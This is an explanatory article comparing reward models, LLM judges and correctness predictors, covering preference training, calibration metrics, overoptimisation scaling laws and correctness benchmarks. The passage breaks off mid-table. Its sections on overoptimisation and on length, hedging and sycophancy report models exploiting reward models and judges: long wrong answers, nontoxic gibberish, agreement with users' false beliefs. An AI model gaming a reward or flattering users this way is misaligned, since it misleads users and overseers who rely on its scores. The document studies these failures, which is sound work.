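# Reward models, LLM judges and correctness predictors: how they differ

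## What each of the three scores takes in and gives out

Developers need to measure how good a large language model's answers are, both to train the model and to decide when to rely on it. People can read only a small part of what these models write, so automatic scores cover much of the rest. A *reward model* is trained to give a number to a question and its answer, usually so that a language model can learn to write answers that get high numbers. An *LLM judge* is a language model instructed in ordinary words to grade or compare finished answers. A *correctness predictor* estimates the chance that a particular language model will answer a question correctly, before that model has written anything. All three can attach a number to a question, which makes them easy to mix up, but the numbers mean different things.

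The *target model* is the language model whose answers are scored or whose success is being predicted. *Ground truth* is what determines whether an answer is correct, either an accepted answer or a check such as a unit test, which runs code and compares the result with the expected one.

This invented example shows how the scores differ. A user asks a target model twice at what temperature water boils on the summit of Everest, and the replies differ because the model's output is partly random. Reply A is a smooth paragraph on how thin air lowers the boiling point, with a friendly aside about making tea at altitude, and it gives the answer as 85 °C. Reply B is "About 70 °C." The true boiling point is about 70 °C, so A is wrong and B is right. The scores given for these replies below are also invented.

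### The scores as functions

A reward model is a function r(x, y) of a question x and a finished answer y. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes one trained at OpenAI on contractors' rankings of several answers to the same prompt. Because of this training, the difference between two answers' scores is the log-odds that a labeller will prefer the first to the second. If r(x, A) = 2.1 and r(x, B) = 0.9, the difference is 1.2. Since 1/(1 + e^−1.2) is about 0.77, the reward model predicts a 77% chance that a labeller would pick A, the wrong but pleasant reply.

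The score of 2.1 means very little on its own, because adding 10 to both scores would leave the 77% unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, shifting the scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged 0. Since training only compares answers to the same prompt, even adding a different constant for each prompt would fit the rankings equally well. So if the Everest answer gets a reward of 2.1 and an answer about tax law gets 1.5, we can't conclude from these rewards alone that the Everest answer is better.

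An LLM judge also needs finished answers. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, writes judging as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the C's are one or more candidate answers and R is a score for each, a ranking, or a selection of the best. For a single answer this becomes J(x, y). The judge can also be given a rubric (a list of grading criteria) or a *reference answer* (a known correct answer) to use while grading. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, points out that a reward model always scores each answer separately. A pairwise judge instead receives two answers together and may return only a choice between them.

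Adding a reference answer can greatly change an LLM judge's scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample prompt that requests a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. With that prompt, a judge with weak knowledge of high-altitude physics might give reply A an 8 and reply B a 6. If the prompt also included "about 70 °C" as the reference, the same judge might give A a 2 and B a 9. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) similarly includes a reference in a prompt that has the judge compare the answer with it before rating the answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends references for factual tasks on which the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

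A correctness predictor takes in a question x and a target model m, but no answer y, and gives out p(x, m), the probability that m will answer x correctly. *Question-only predictor* is a more exact name, since some other models of correctness do take in the answer. *Training on the Test Set* (Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, 2022) proposed an early version called the *assessor*, a conditional probability estimator that learns from a system's results on test data. The labels come from running the target model on many questions beforehand. In *No Answer Needed*, for example, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) put each question to the model, compared its answer with the accepted one, and recorded a 0 or a 1.

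For the Everest question, say p(x, m) = 0.6. The number is available before the target model writes its first word, and it is the same whether reply A or reply B turns up. No amount of skill in the predictor gets around this. As Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues note, when the target model samples its answers at random, the label is itself partly random, and a predictor can at best match the odds. (They set the randomness to zero in their own experiments, so that each question had one answer and one label.)

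Another difference is that p(x, m) depends on the target model m. If a stronger model is substituted, p should rise, while r(x, y) for a given piece of text stays the same. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) observe in *Generalized Correctness Models* that reward models are deliberately given no information about which model wrote an answer, because an answer should not earn reward merely for coming from a model that is usually right. For a predictor, the target model's track record is most of the available information.

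| | Reward model | LLM judge | Question-only predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written as | r(x, y) | J(x, y), plus an optional reference answer or rubric | p(x, m) |
| Takes in | Question and finished answer | Question, one or more finished answers, instructions in words | Question, for a particular target model; no answer |
| Earliest moment | After the target model has answered | After the target model has answered | Before the target model writes anything |
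| Labels it learns from | Usually people's rankings of answers; for some reward models, ground truth | None necessarily (the instructions do that job); some developers fine-tune judges on earlier judgements | The target model's past successes and failures against ground truth |
| Output | A number with no fixed range | A grade, ranking or choice, in the format the prompt sets | Usually a probability from 0 to 1 |
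| Meaning | For rewards from rankings: differences between answers to one question give the log-odds of preference | How well the answer meets the instructions, on the judge's reading | Expected rate of success on questions like this one |
| Everest, reply A (wrong) | 2.1 | 8 without the reference, 2 with it | 0.6 |
| Everest, reply B (right) | 0.9 | 6 without the reference, 9 with it | 0.6 |

### Two axes, and the hybrids between them

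The columns of the table differ in two respects. The first is whether the score measures soft quality or correctness. The second is whether the score is based on the answer or only on the question.

A criterion is "soft" here if it rests on human judgement, with no ground truth to check against. Toxicity and fit to the user's intent are the standard examples. The labellers of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and no reference answer could settle the remaining disagreements. For a time, the researchers also had labellers mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but they stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the text. Soft criteria still matter, since a toxic reply from a customer service system can easily do more damage than a wrong boiling point.

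Soft criteria can also include truth. The same labellers had instructions to weigh a response's truthfulness along with its other merits, and on tasks such as summarisation the finished models made up information about half as often as GPT-3, the model they started from (21% against 41%). Some of that gain may come from the example answers that labellers also wrote for training, rather than from the reward model. Still, a preference score carries some information about correctness. How much depends on the instructions, which put helpfulness first when Ouyang and colleagues collected training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in their final evaluations.

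The work of Xiao and colleagues shows the evidence axis most clearly. They trained language models on two nearly identical prompts. With the first, the trained model sees the question and the target model's response, and answers yes or no to whether the response is correct. The second omits the response, and the trained model answers yes or no to whether the named model *will* respond correctly. In both cases the score is the probability of "yes". The version that sees the response is an *answer-conditioned correctness model*. On the Everest question, it might give 0.2 to reply A and 0.9 to reply B, while the question-only version would give 0.6 to both.

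*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for predictors, does not allow them to use the target model's output. The rule is meant partly to avoid running the model on questions it will predictably fail, and partly to keep persuasive wrong answers from misleading the predictor. Predictors may use the model's internal activations (the numbers inside it as it processes the question), which provide somewhat richer evidence than the question alone.

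The two axes give four combinations. A *preference reward model*, trained on people's choices, scores soft quality from the answer. A *verifier*, a reward model trained on correctness labels, scores correctness from the answer, as do the answer-conditioned models just described. A predictor estimates correctness from the question only. The fourth combination is soft quality estimated from the question only, for instance the chance that a given prompt will draw a toxic reply. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that their framework could equally take safety scores as its target, although the current version covers only success.

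An LLM judge's place on the first axis depends on its prompt, which determines the property it grades. *TruthRL* (2025) instructs a judge to take the ground truth as always correct and to return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so softer qualities have little influence on the score. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such a verdict as the training reward, with 1 for an answer the judge finds correct and 0 otherwise, so the judge takes the place of a reward model. The paper warns that weaker judges may accept wrong answers that are excessively long, and that the model in training then learns to exploit this. Reply A is a mild example of such an answer.

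A score's name is not a reliable guide to what it takes in or gives out. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025) uses the term "generative reward model" for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an off-the-shelf language model prompted to return a correctness score between 0 and 1 without a reference answer. By the definitions above, it is a judge. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) computes its reward without human rankings, as 1 minus the toxicity score from a ready-made classifier, so a text with toxicity 0.1 gets a reward of 0.9. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets its grades from the hidden states of a small model, with no written verdict.

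A correctness predictor can also be a hybrid because an LLM judge supplied its training labels. Xiao and colleagues' target models answered in free text, so they had a judge with access to the ground truth decide which answers were correct, and trained their predictors on its decisions. Strictly, such a predictor estimates the chance that the judge will pass the answer. If the judge systematically passes long wrong answers, p(x, m) includes that error.

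### AUROC, Brier score and calibration

To find out how well a score tracks correctness, researchers mostly use a few standard measures.

*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly drawn correct case scores higher than a randomly drawn incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a predictor gives 0.9 and 0.6 to two questions that the target model then gets right, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two that it gets wrong. The correct case scores higher in three of the four correct-incorrect pairs, so AUROC is 0.75.

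The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure:

BS = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − vᵢ)²

For the same four questions it is (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.04)/4 = 0.175. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. If the Everest question had received reply A, its term would have been 0.36 instead of 0.16.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated predictor gives 0.7 for each of 100 questions, the target model should get about 70 of them right. The Everest question alone can't show whether 0.6 was a calibrated prediction, because the target model's answer is either right or wrong.

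A predictor can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. Halving every prediction in the example leaves AUROC at 0.75, because the order hasn't changed, but worsens the Brier score to about 0.23. If a target model gets 70% of questions right, a predictor that returns 0.7 every time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it is useless for picking out the questions the model will get wrong.

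Xiao and colleagues observed the first of these gaps when they trained an answer-conditioned predictor on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and tested it on TriviaQA (trivia questions). The predictor ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.896, but its expected calibration error (the average difference between predicted and observed rates of correctness) was 0.105. Re-mapping its probabilities using 5% of the TriviaQA data cut the error to 0.031 without changing the AUROC.

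The scale of the Brier score also depends on how often the target model succeeds, so Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it inconvenient for comparing predictors across target models and prefer AUROC for that. To illustrate how predictability differs from ability, they compare a system that is right 66% of the time, whose predictor has a Brier score of 0.132, with one that is right only 50% of the time, whose predictor has a Brier score of 0.029. The weaker system may well be safer for a user who can reject questions.

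Only AUROC can be applied directly to scores that aren't probabilities. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues rely on this because their predictor returns a position along a line, not a percentage. AUROC also works for rewards, at least among answers to one question. The wrong Everest reply got 2.1 and the right one 0.9, so that pair counts as an error. But a reward of 2.1 has no Brier score, because it isn't a probability. A judge's 8 out of 10 can be read as a probability of 0.8 only if a comparison with ground truth shows that 80% of the answers with that grade are correct.

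## Reward models trained on human preferences

Most reward models for language models are preference reward models, which developers use to train the target model or to pick the best of several answers. Ouyang and colleagues built an influential early one for InstructGPT, their name for their finished language models, and described each step of building it.

### From rankings to a single number

The dataset had about 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine sampled answers from best to worst. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. To save money, the researchers had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each.

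Ouyang and colleagues then turned a language model into a scorer. They removed its last layer, which scores every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and trained the network to output one number for a whole question and answer. They started from a model that they had already fine-tuned on example answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such fine-tuning can matter. A reward model made from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model picked the designated better answer 72.9% of the time on RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 answer pairs. One made from a version already fine-tuned on example answers reached 84.2%.

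Training then adjusts the network so that the answers labellers preferred get higher scores than the ones they rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts two scores into a probability of preference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = e^r(x, y₁) / (e^r(x, y₁) + e^r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). If the labeller did prefer y₁, the loss for that pair is

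loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Suppose the reward model gives y₁ a score of 1.2 and y₂ a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the labeller prefers y₁ is σ(1) = 0.73. If the labeller does prefer y₁, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. The slope of the loss with respect to each score then has a size of 0.27, and training pushes the score of y₁ up and the score of y₂ down in proportion to it. If the labeller prefers y₂ instead, the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31, the slope has a size of 0.73, and the scores are pushed the other way. Choices to which the model assigned a low probability therefore change it most.

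Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, because each of the K answers appears in K − 1 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They solved this by treating all the pairs from one ranking as a single training example. They also tested reward models by holding out one fifth of the labellers at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labellers in their training data and 69.6% of those made by the held-out labellers. Both figures are close to the rate at which labellers agreed with one another.

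### Why the score has no fixed zero

The earlier warning against comparing rewards across questions follows from this loss, which depends on the two scores only through their difference. Take any function b(x) of the question and add it to every score:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + b(x)

For two answers to the same question, b(x) cancels:

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + b(x) − r(x, y₂) − b(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

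Every pair in the training data consists of two answers to the same question, so r′ and r have the same total loss. If b(x) = −5 for the question above, the scores become −3.8 and −4.8, but the probability is still 0.73 and the loss is still 0.31. In practice, b(x) isn't arbitrary in a trained network, and comparing scores across questions may well give some usable information, but the training data has no labels for such comparisons.

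Multiplying the scores by a constant changes the loss. Doubling them from 1.2 and 0.2 to 2.4 and 0.4, for example, raises the predicted probability that a labeller prefers y₁ from 0.73 to 0.88. That fits the data worse if 73% of labellers prefer y₁.

A reward model's score is not the probability that an answer is correct. Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 could belong to two correct answers, one worded more clearly than the other, or to two wrong answers, one of which sounds better. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same in both cases because its only label is which answer the labeller preferred. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes both this loss and one that uses a correct-or-incorrect label for each answer, which trains the model to output a probability of correctness.

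For the reward model's main uses, the missing zero does no harm. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers to a question gives the same result whatever b(x) is. The same holds for training the target model. Ouyang and colleagues gave their target model the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from its starting point:

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here π₀(y | x) and π(y | x) are the probabilities that the starting model and the model in training assign to answer y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The model that maximises this on average is π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β). Adding b(x) to the reward multiplies the right-hand side by the same factor, e^(b(x)/β), for every answer to the question, so the factor cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

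### User intent and toxicity in InstructGPT

Helpfulness, truth and toxicity affect the reward model only through the labellers' choices, because the loss has no term for them. Their effect therefore depends on what the researchers told the labellers to look for.

The instructions that Ouyang and colleagues published come from their final evaluations. Under these instructions, a helpful output follows the user's intention, which includes answering the question the user meant to ask and not rambling. A truthful output does not make up details or mislead. A harmless output causes no physical, psychological or social harm, so it avoids, for example, threatening language and denigrating members of a group. Truthfulness and harmlessness took priority over helpfulness in these evaluations, except when an output was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, in a field where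 little was at stake.

The reward model, however, learned from the earlier rankings, which put helpfulness first. The labellers had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what each user wanted, and they skipped prompts where the task was very unclear. "User intent" in this reward model therefore means what about 40 contractors inferred from the text of a prompt.

Training did not score toxicity separately. The researchers measured it afterwards on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web that often lead language models to produce toxic text. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, and had labellers rate them from 0 (not at all toxic) to 2 (unambiguously toxic), defining toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable text. Labellers also rated whether each continuation was plausible and whether it was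 more toxic than the opening would suggest.

When the prompt asked for a respectful continuation, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. This is roughly what one would expect from a reward for doing what the user asks. In the human ratings, the least toxic model was the one fine-tuned only on example answers, without a reward model. Its continuations were also the least plausible and the labellers ranked them last, possibly because they were very short or degenerate.

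### Separate scores for separate attributes

A single ranking doesn't show why a person preferred one answer to another. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA instead had people rate each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their reward model has five outputs, and training minimises the squared difference between each output and the corresponding rating.

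This removes the freedom to add b(x). If people rated an answer 3.2 for helpfulness and the model returns 3.0, the squared error is 0.04, and adding 1 to the score raises the error to 0.64. The scores are therefore predicted ratings on a common scale and can be compared across questions.

A predicted correctness rating still differs from a probability of being correct. *HelpSteer* (2023), from whose guidelines Wang and colleagues derived theirs, defines a correct response as one that has no mistakes and covers everything the instruction required, so a true but incomplete answer gets a lower rating. The raters also had no ground truth for most questions, and the researchers filtered out prompts that contained code because the raters lacked programming expertise.

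In the finished data, correctness and helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.94. Wang and colleagues attribute this to nearly all the answers being coherent, so that factual accuracy decided which were helpful. Raters may instead have scored answers they liked higher on both measures, and the correlation alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Wang and colleagues' raters initially agreed on helpfulness with a weighted Cohen's kappa of only 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Wang and colleagues then clarified the guidelines, used at least three raters per answer, dropped unreliable raters and removed answers on which the raters still disagreed widely. These steps raised agreement to 0.79 but removed about half of the annotations. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on the resulting 10,000 or so answer pairs scored 88.8% on RewardBench, compared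 with 66.1% when trained on the older HelpSteer data. Both datasets rate the same five attributes, so the improvement most likely comes from better ratings and answers rather than from having five scores. RewardBench mixes chat, safety and reasoning tasks, so 88.8% isn't the rate at which the model picks correct answers.

To rank answers by five scores, a developer has to combine them. Ahrabian and colleagues searched for the weights that most often gave the higher combined score to the answer people had preferred. The choice of weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose the friendly but wrong Everest reply, which gave the boiling point as 85 °C, scores 3.0 for helpfulness and 1.0 for correctness, while the terse, correct reply scores 2.5 and 4.0. The wrong reply ranks higher on helpfulness alone, but the correct one ranks higher when the two scores are weighted equally, with an average of 3.25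 against 2.0.

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. People marked the stretches of text that were irrelevant or factually wrong, and noted when information was missing. One model scored the relevance of each part of a sentence, another the factual accuracy of each sentence, and a third the completeness of the whole answer. The target model's reward was a weighted sum of these scores.

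In one illustration, a sample answer about boiling water at altitude first states that water takes longer to boil there, which earns +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for accuracy. Its second sentence explains that water boils at a lower temperature at altitude and earns +0.3 and +0.5. An ordinary preference reward gives the whole answer a single score of −0.35, which doesn't show where the mistake is. Annotators also agreed with one another more on the specific errors than on which of two answers was better overall. Changing the weights of the three rewards produced target models that behaved differently, and the researchers found that raising one reward can lower another.

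### Toxicity classifiers as rewards

If toxicity is the only concern, a developer can skip the comparisons and use an existing classifier. Perspective API, which was trained on millions of online comments that people had rated for toxicity, scores text from 0 (non-toxic) to 1 (toxic). Wu and colleagues used 1 minus this score as the reward, and *Beyond Sparse Rewards* later did the same. The classifier receives only the text of the answer, so a polite wrong answer and a polite right one can both get a reward close to 1.

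GPT-2 large, an older language model, was trained in two ways to produce less toxic text. One version got a single reward after the whole text. The other got a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity of the text before that sentence minus the toxicity of the text including it. The intermediate terms cancel, so these rewards add up to the starting toxicity minus the final toxicity, which differs from the whole-text reward only by a constant. Both versions therefore had the same goal, but the sentence-level rewards identified more precisely which sentence had caused the toxicity.

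| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| GeDi (steers word choice while generating) | 0.154 | 24.78 |
| DExperts (steers word choice while generating) | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| Reward for the whole text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Reward after each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Toxicity here is the highest Perspective score among four samples, averaged over prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, and lower values suggest more fluent writing. The sentence-level reward cut toxicity by more than half with almost no loss of fluency.

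Perspective provided both the reward and the final measurement for this result, so any systematic error in the classifier would have gone unnoticed. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) avoids this problem by training its own reward model on 2 million rated texts, with separate outputs for toxicity, threats, insults and four other labels. It measures the results with both Perspective, whose scores can change over time, and a different classifier whose weights are public. Both classifiers gave the same relative results.

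A classifier that measures only toxicity also gives nonsense a good score. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) describes training GPT-2 large with verbal labels, from "very toxic" to "nontoxic", instead of a numerical reward. According to the paper, a penalty for drifting from the original model was important because without it the model could end up writing only nontoxic gibberish.

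### Overoptimisation

The gibberish is an extreme case of what researchers call *overoptimisation*, in which increasing the reward past some point makes the answers worse. This happens because a reward model approximates what people want, and the approximation gets worse as the target model's answers become less like those in the reward model's training data.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the effect carefully. Asking people to judge answers at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of these labels, optimised answers against the proxies, and tracked how the gold score changed.

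They optimised in two ways. *Best-of-n* sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Reinforcement learning changes the target model itself. To express the amount of optimisation, they used the KL divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the optimised model's answers, which is 0 if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

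Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the size of the proxy and on its training data (this β is unrelated to the strength of the penalty above). For best-of-n, setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best of about 6 answers improves the gold score by 0.75, and choosing the best of about 150 improves it by 1.0. Choosing the best of about 22,000 improves it by only 0.75, even though the proxy reward is still rising. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The reinforcement learning fit probably fails close to d = 0, where the formula has an infinite slope.

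Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000 and found that it still fit. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell less. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger target model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

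Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline by itself. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Then selecting answers whose proxy reward is higher by d raises the expected gold reward by d × Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)). If the variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. More noise makes the gain smaller, but the expected gold reward never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to patterns that hold in the training data and fail outside it. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps.

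Direct alignment methods train the target model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but they also have this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement-learning curve to their results, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for the exact formula is weaker than the evidence for the rise and fall.

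Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the outcome. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one based on more recent models. Their gold model is a 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.3, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n could reach with each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 sampled answers per prompt.

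This peak grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57%. A statistical test could not separate the first two, though it favoured √(log M) for the larger proxies. For the two smaller proxies, the researchers repeated the analysis after replacing the gold model's consistent labels with noisy ones, about a third of which differed from the originals. The trend was the same, with a slightly looser fit.

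Their theory explains why growth is so slow. If the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the improvement over the starting model is at most

s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of N normal draws lies only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by just 37%. The formula also implies that K should grow in line with log(pM). If K is larger than that, the extra optimisation can't raise the limit on the gold reward any further, and it risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

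These figures are probably optimistic for a developer. Aouad and colleagues chose the best n using the gold reward, but a developer who has only the proxy can't tell which n gives the highest gold reward. They also reweighted and selected existing answers instead of training a target model, and name tests with real people and real training as future work.

Common remedies have had mixed results. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the drift penalty that Ouyang and colleagues used did not improve the best gold score at a given KL divergence. It worked like stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings. Stopping earlier is still useful if further training would make the model produce gibberish.

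Collecting fresh comparisons during training looks more promising in theory. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the final gold score by βd log k. They assume that the coefficients stay the same from round to round, and did not test this.

Optimising for preference can also reduce accuracy on other tasks. InstructGPT's training initially lowered its scores on several public benchmarks, including two reading-comprehension tests, SQuAD and DROP. Strengthening the drift penalty never fully restored its scores on those two tests. Ouyang and colleagues had more success mixing in some of GPT-3's original training on ordinary text. This reduced the declines on all the benchmarks they tested, but the model still scored below GPT-3 on DROP, translation and a newer version of SQuAD.

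### Length, hedging and agreement with the user

Length is the best-documented feature that reward models can mistake for quality. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, optimised models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better. Wang and colleagues suggest this happens because longer answers tend to be more helpful on average, and a choice between two answers doesn't show whether the labeller liked the length or the content.

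Better ratings seem to weaken the link between length and helpfulness. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was 0.26 in the original HelpSteer data and 0.06 in HelpSteer2, and the correlation between helpfulness and the number of characters fell from 0.20 to 0.08. Wang and colleagues read this as a sign that their raters were less swayed by long answers. But the answers in HelpSteer2 were also three times as long on average, so the more careful rating procedure may not explain the whole drop. These correlations describe the labels and don't show how long the answers of a target model trained on them would become.

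Wang and colleagues also argue that predicting verbosity as a separate score helps a reward model distinguish length from quality, but their comparison of datasets doesn't isolate that effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested a direct correction for length and found that it changed the trade-off between drift and quality but didn't prevent overoptimisation, and might have made it worse. It also found that smaller models relied more heavily on simple features, such as length, than larger models did.

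A reward model can learn to favour hedging in the same way. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims. Labellers may then have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model would have learned that preference.

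*Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. Suppose the user in the Everest example says they believe the answer is 85 °C. A labeller who doesn't know the boiling point may prefer a reply that confirms this, and training on many such choices would teach the reward model to score agreement highly. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists sycophancy, hallucination and social bias among the faults that better reward design should reduce.

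InstructGPT sometimes accepts a false premise in a question. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories about the benefits and added only at the end that no hard scientific evidence supported them. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of training prompts with false premises, rather than to labellers preferring agreement. They believed that deliberately collecting prompts on which the model fails could greatly reduce both this fault and the model's hedging, but they did not try it.

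If labellers do prefer agreement, a larger reward model or more comparisons from the same people would only reproduce that preference more accurately. The experiments with gold models can't detect this kind of error, because they treat the gold score as the truth. Gao and colleagues call the gap between what labellers choose and what people want a separate source of overoptimisation, and say the main limitation of their study is that it leaves this gap out.

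## Reward models trained on correctness

People often prefer correct answers, so a preference reward model might pick them out fairly well without training on correctness. Researchers have tested this on answers that a program can mark right or wrong, with modest results. Developers therefore also train verifiers, and in some fields they replace the learned reward model with the marking program.

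### How often preference reward models choose the correct answer

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early large test, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The correctness part of PPE has 2,555 questions from five existing tests, which cover general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), short programming tasks (MBPP-Plus) and following precise instructions (IFEval). For each question, one of four language models wrote 32 answers, and unit tests or text-matching code marked each one right or wrong. The researchers dropped most questions that the model got right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. They then paired right and wrong answers to the same question, so random guessing would pick the right answer half the time.

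The best of nine reward models, Athene-RM-70B, picked the right answer in 69% of pairs. Most of the others scored between 60% and 64%. Athene-RM-70B did best in mathematics (79%) and worst in graduate-level science (59%). In programming, two of the nine scored below chance, at 49% and 44%.

PPE also includes votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing anonymous language models, on 16,038 pairs of answers. Always choosing the longer answer agreed with 59.8% of the votes, slightly more than Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a reward model with 340 billion parameters (59.3%). On the correctness pairs, the same rule scored 46% overall and only 31% in programming. A reward model that has learned to favour length can therefore match human preferences fairly well while often choosing incorrect code.

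Frick and colleagues also used each of the nine reward models to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and collected 12,190 votes on the resulting models. A reward model's accuracy on human preferences predicted these votes better than its accuracy on correctness did, which makes sense because the votes are also preferences. A developer who wants popular answers may reasonably choose a reward model that isn't the best at recognising correct ones.

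*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct replacement for the original RewardBench, and it is harder. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model has to give the highest score to the one acceptable answer out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Its score depends on whether every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

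The table gives percentages for the highest-scoring reward model in the paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as an LLM judge.

| Domain | Prompts | Basis of the labels | Skywork reward model | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Agreement between two language models | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Math | 183 | Majority vote, then a manual check | 77.6 | 89.8 |
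| Safety | 450 | Rubrics and a manual check | 96.7 | 88.1 |
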